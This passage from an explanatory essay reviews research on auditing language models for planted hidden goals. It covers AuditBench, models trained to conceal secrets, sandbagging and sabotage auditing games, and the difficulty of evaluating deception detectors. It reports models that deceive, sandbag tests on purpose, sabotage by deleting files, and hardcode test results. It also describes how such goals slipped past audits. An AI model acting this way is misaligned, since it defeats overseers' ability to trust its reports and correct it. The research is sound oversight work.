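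The four groups of models are the same size, so these gains and losses nearly cancel, and the internal tools average about 35 percent. Much of the loss comes from one tool, which steers a model towards honesty. The steering often made the model confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them, which cut the agent's success rate with this tool to 22.3 percent. The other four tools average about 39 percent, slightly better than conversation alone.

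Internal tools sometimes gave the agent a useful clue. One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In one version of the model, the agent found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 attempts through conversation. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two behavioural tools.

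At other times the agent had the right clue and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its program. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. It made a similar mistake with behavioural evidence, concluding that a model was sycophantic after reading summaries of conversations in which the model became more and more excitable. A tool's success rate therefore depends partly on the auditor, and an agent more capable than Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, might succeed more often with the same tools.

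### Models with secrets

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender but claimed not to know the user's gender. Another followed instructions written in a simple code but refused to decode them. A third gave hints about a secret word. The auditor was a smaller AI model that started with information about what kind of secret to look for, which gave it a large advantage over a real auditor.

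When the auditor asked for the secret directly, the best methods again used only behaviour. The auditor uncovered the gender and the coded instructions more than 90 percent of the time by giving the model the opening words of a confession to finish, or by having it write the user's side of the conversation. Internal methods also beat simply reading the answers, but by a smaller margin. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain no sign of it. Internal methods helped more consistently when the model had to use the secret to answer ordinary questions.

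| Models | Behaviour only | With internals |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues' model, human teams | 0 of 1 team | 3 of 3 teams, which also had the training data |
| All AuditBench models | 35.5% by conversation, 58.0% with the best tool | About 35% on average |
| AuditBench, planted with documents, weaker training against confessions | 40.2% by conversation, 86.6% with the best tool | 46.9% on average |
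| AuditBench, planted with conversations, stronger training against confessions | At most 2.1 points better than conversation | At most 2.1 points better than conversation, 3.8 points worse on average |
| Cywiński and colleagues, gender and coded instructions, asked directly | Over 90% with the best methods | Better than reading the answers, worse than the best behavioural methods |
| Cywiński and colleagues, secret word, asked directly | Largely ineffective | Largely ineffective |

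Behavioural methods did best when a model didn't reveal its secret as the assistant but did reveal it when writing in other roles. Internal methods did better than ordinary conversation when a model was using its secret, or when a feature pointed to a subject the auditor hadn't thought of. Neither did well on the AuditBench models that were trained on sample conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Those models may be the most relevant to concerns about a capable model that hides its goal on purpose.

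### Games that include innocent models

AuditBench can't show how often auditors wrongly accuse a model, because all its models have a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run at the UK AI Security Institute that included innocent models. Two of the five models sandbagged, meaning they concealed their abilities, for example by doing badly in a test on purpose. The other three did not, but their makers could add distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

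After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had accused all three innocent models and missed one that was sandbagging. The probes did better than the behavioural methods and correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models, but the distracting habits also triggered them. After another 80 person-hours in which they could train the models, the auditors got two of the five right, the same score they would have got by accusing all five.

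Training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so it didn't reliably identify the ones that were. But a developer who only wants to know what a model can do could use this method without knowing whether the model had been sandbagging.

Auditors did much better when the models sabotaged openly. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting files, and mixed them with two versions that were not trained to do so. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher had two hours to reach a verdict. He classified all five models correctly using only behavioural evidence.

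The agent's reports and average scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs. Its transcripts of the other two contained clear examples of sabotage and statements of intent to commit it, but the agent left these out when it summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A developer could therefore have decisive evidence in its transcripts and still report that its audit found nothing.

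### What a clean audit is worth

One confirmed hidden goal shows that a model has one, but the value of an audit that finds none depends on how often the auditors would have found a goal that was there. The results from AuditBench give a rough idea of how much this detection rate matters. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that an auditor initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that her audit would never report one in a model without one.

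| Success rate she assumes | Chance of finding a goal that is there | Her estimate after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool, models planted with documents, weaker training against confessions | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Average tool, models planted with conversations, stronger training against confessions | 22.2% | 8.0% |

An auditor of a real model wouldn't know which row applied, because that depends on how the model acquired its goal and how well it had learned to hide it. All three estimates are also optimistic, because passing an audit is weaker evidence of innocence when innocent models pass less often, and Taylor and colleagues' auditors cleared none of the innocent models.

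A few successes also can't establish a low miss rate. The researcher in Anthropic's game caught all three saboteurs, but he would have had a 5 percent chance of doing so even if his true miss rate were 63 percent. By the same standard, an agent that found all 14 of AuditBench's behaviours could still have a miss rate of 19 percent. By the 3/n rule, researchers would need to plant about 60 different goals, and auditors would need to find every one, to show that an audit misses fewer than 5 percent.

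The average detection rate also matters less than the rate for the goals that are hardest to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied a loyalty that appeared only in narrow circumstances. They report that a fixed set of behavioural tests never exposed it unless the auditors knew whom it favoured, but that checking the training data did identify the examples responsible.

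### Whether planted goals resemble natural ones

A miss rate measured on planted goals may not apply to goals that arise in ordinary training. Planted goals may be easier to find because researchers usually add them through brief training on one subject, which can leave obvious traces in a model's activations. A goal that developed gradually, over many kinds of task, might not leave such traces. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model without any unrelated conversations, and internal methods worked unrealistically well on the model with the secret word. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated material.

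Planted goals may also be harder to find than goals that arise in ordinary training. Researchers train these models specifically to withstand interrogation, which ordinary training may not do. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained their models directly to sandbag, so the models could do it without reasoning about it in writing. A model that sandbagged without being trained to might write out its reasons where a monitor could read them.

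Careless planting can distort the comparison between methods. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared two models that each displayed the same planted habit 71 percent of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other had deteriorated so much that it repeated itself. The logit lens detected signs of the habit more often in the first model. Across 19 models, it also tended to work better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). So a study of damaged models could underestimate what an internal method would find in a real product.

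Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model with a planted habit keeps its general abilities and still writes and reasons naturally. They also suggest averaging its weights with those of the original model, which weakens the habit but repairs some of the damage done by planting it. They tried this on habits that a medical model might plausibly pick up by accident, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women.

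Researchers can also audit models in which nobody has planted anything. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a small share of such a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour and measures how quickly the model learns it. Fast learning could mean that the model was already disposed to behave that way. This is closer to a real audit, but without a planted behaviour, researchers have no known answer to check the result against.

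### The shortage of known cases of deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that planting does not really supply known answers either. Measuring how well a detector works requires examples known to be deceptive and examples known to be honest. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A stick insect misleads predators without trying to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be manipulating its owner, or may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden. One way to tell is to see what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical.

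Training a model on examples of a behaviour changes what it does, but doesn't necessarily give it the beliefs or intentions that would normally explain that behaviour. Training on invented documents may give it the intended belief, but sometimes fails, especially if the belief is implausible. To check, researchers need the same methods they would use to find out what any other model believes. If they then train the model to hide the belief, they lose the easiest check, which is to ask, but they can still look for other effects. For example, Cywiński and colleagues' model gave advice that suited one gender even though it claimed not to know the user's gender.

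Getting an ordinary model to lie raises a different problem, because the model may be writing fiction. In one widely used test, a prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent covering up a security breach, and the president then asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a thriller. The test counts this as dishonest, even though a novelist who writes a character's lie isn't deceiving anyone.

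Researchers also cannot rely only on cases in which a model writes down its intention to deceive. These cases have the same problem as other proxy tasks, because a detector could score well on them and still miss every deception in which the model doesn't write its intention down.

In a comment on *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a lie detection researcher agreed that progress had been slow for these reasons but remained optimistic. The researcher suggested looking for statements that a model makes but believes to be false, whatever its motive. For many factual statements, researchers can measure whether the model believes them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda had considered this idea and found it promising, but they expect similar difficulties because a prompt can change what a model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it insisted on this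 so firmly that they thought it had probably come to believe it.

The narrower target also leaves out much of what an auditor of goals wants to know. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, about a contest for lie detectors, notes that people could often check the lies in the contest against facts, without understanding the model's goals or intentions. EleutherAI expects such checks to become less effective as models become more capable, because a model could also mislead people in how it weighs evidence. A shopping assistant that secretly favoured one company could recommend its products without saying anything false.

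*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that behavioural monitoring has structural limits and that methods using a model's internals are more promising. The audits of planted behaviours don't yet support this, since the best behavioural tools usually did better. But they don't refute it, because few of the audited models hid anything as skilfully as a future model might, and nobody has a reliable set of models that do so for comparing the methods.

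Another commenter questioned whether it makes sense to ask if a language model is really deceiving someone or only playing a deceiver. An actor has his own personality and will drop the role in an emergency, but a language model has learned to imitate many characters, and the helpful assistant may just be the one it plays most often. Planting a goal adds another character that competes with the assistant. The commenter argued that the important question for safety is whether the model would stop playing the deceiver if the stakes became real. An interpretationist would probably agree, since the question is about what the model would do. But it is hard to design a test that is convincing without being dangerous.
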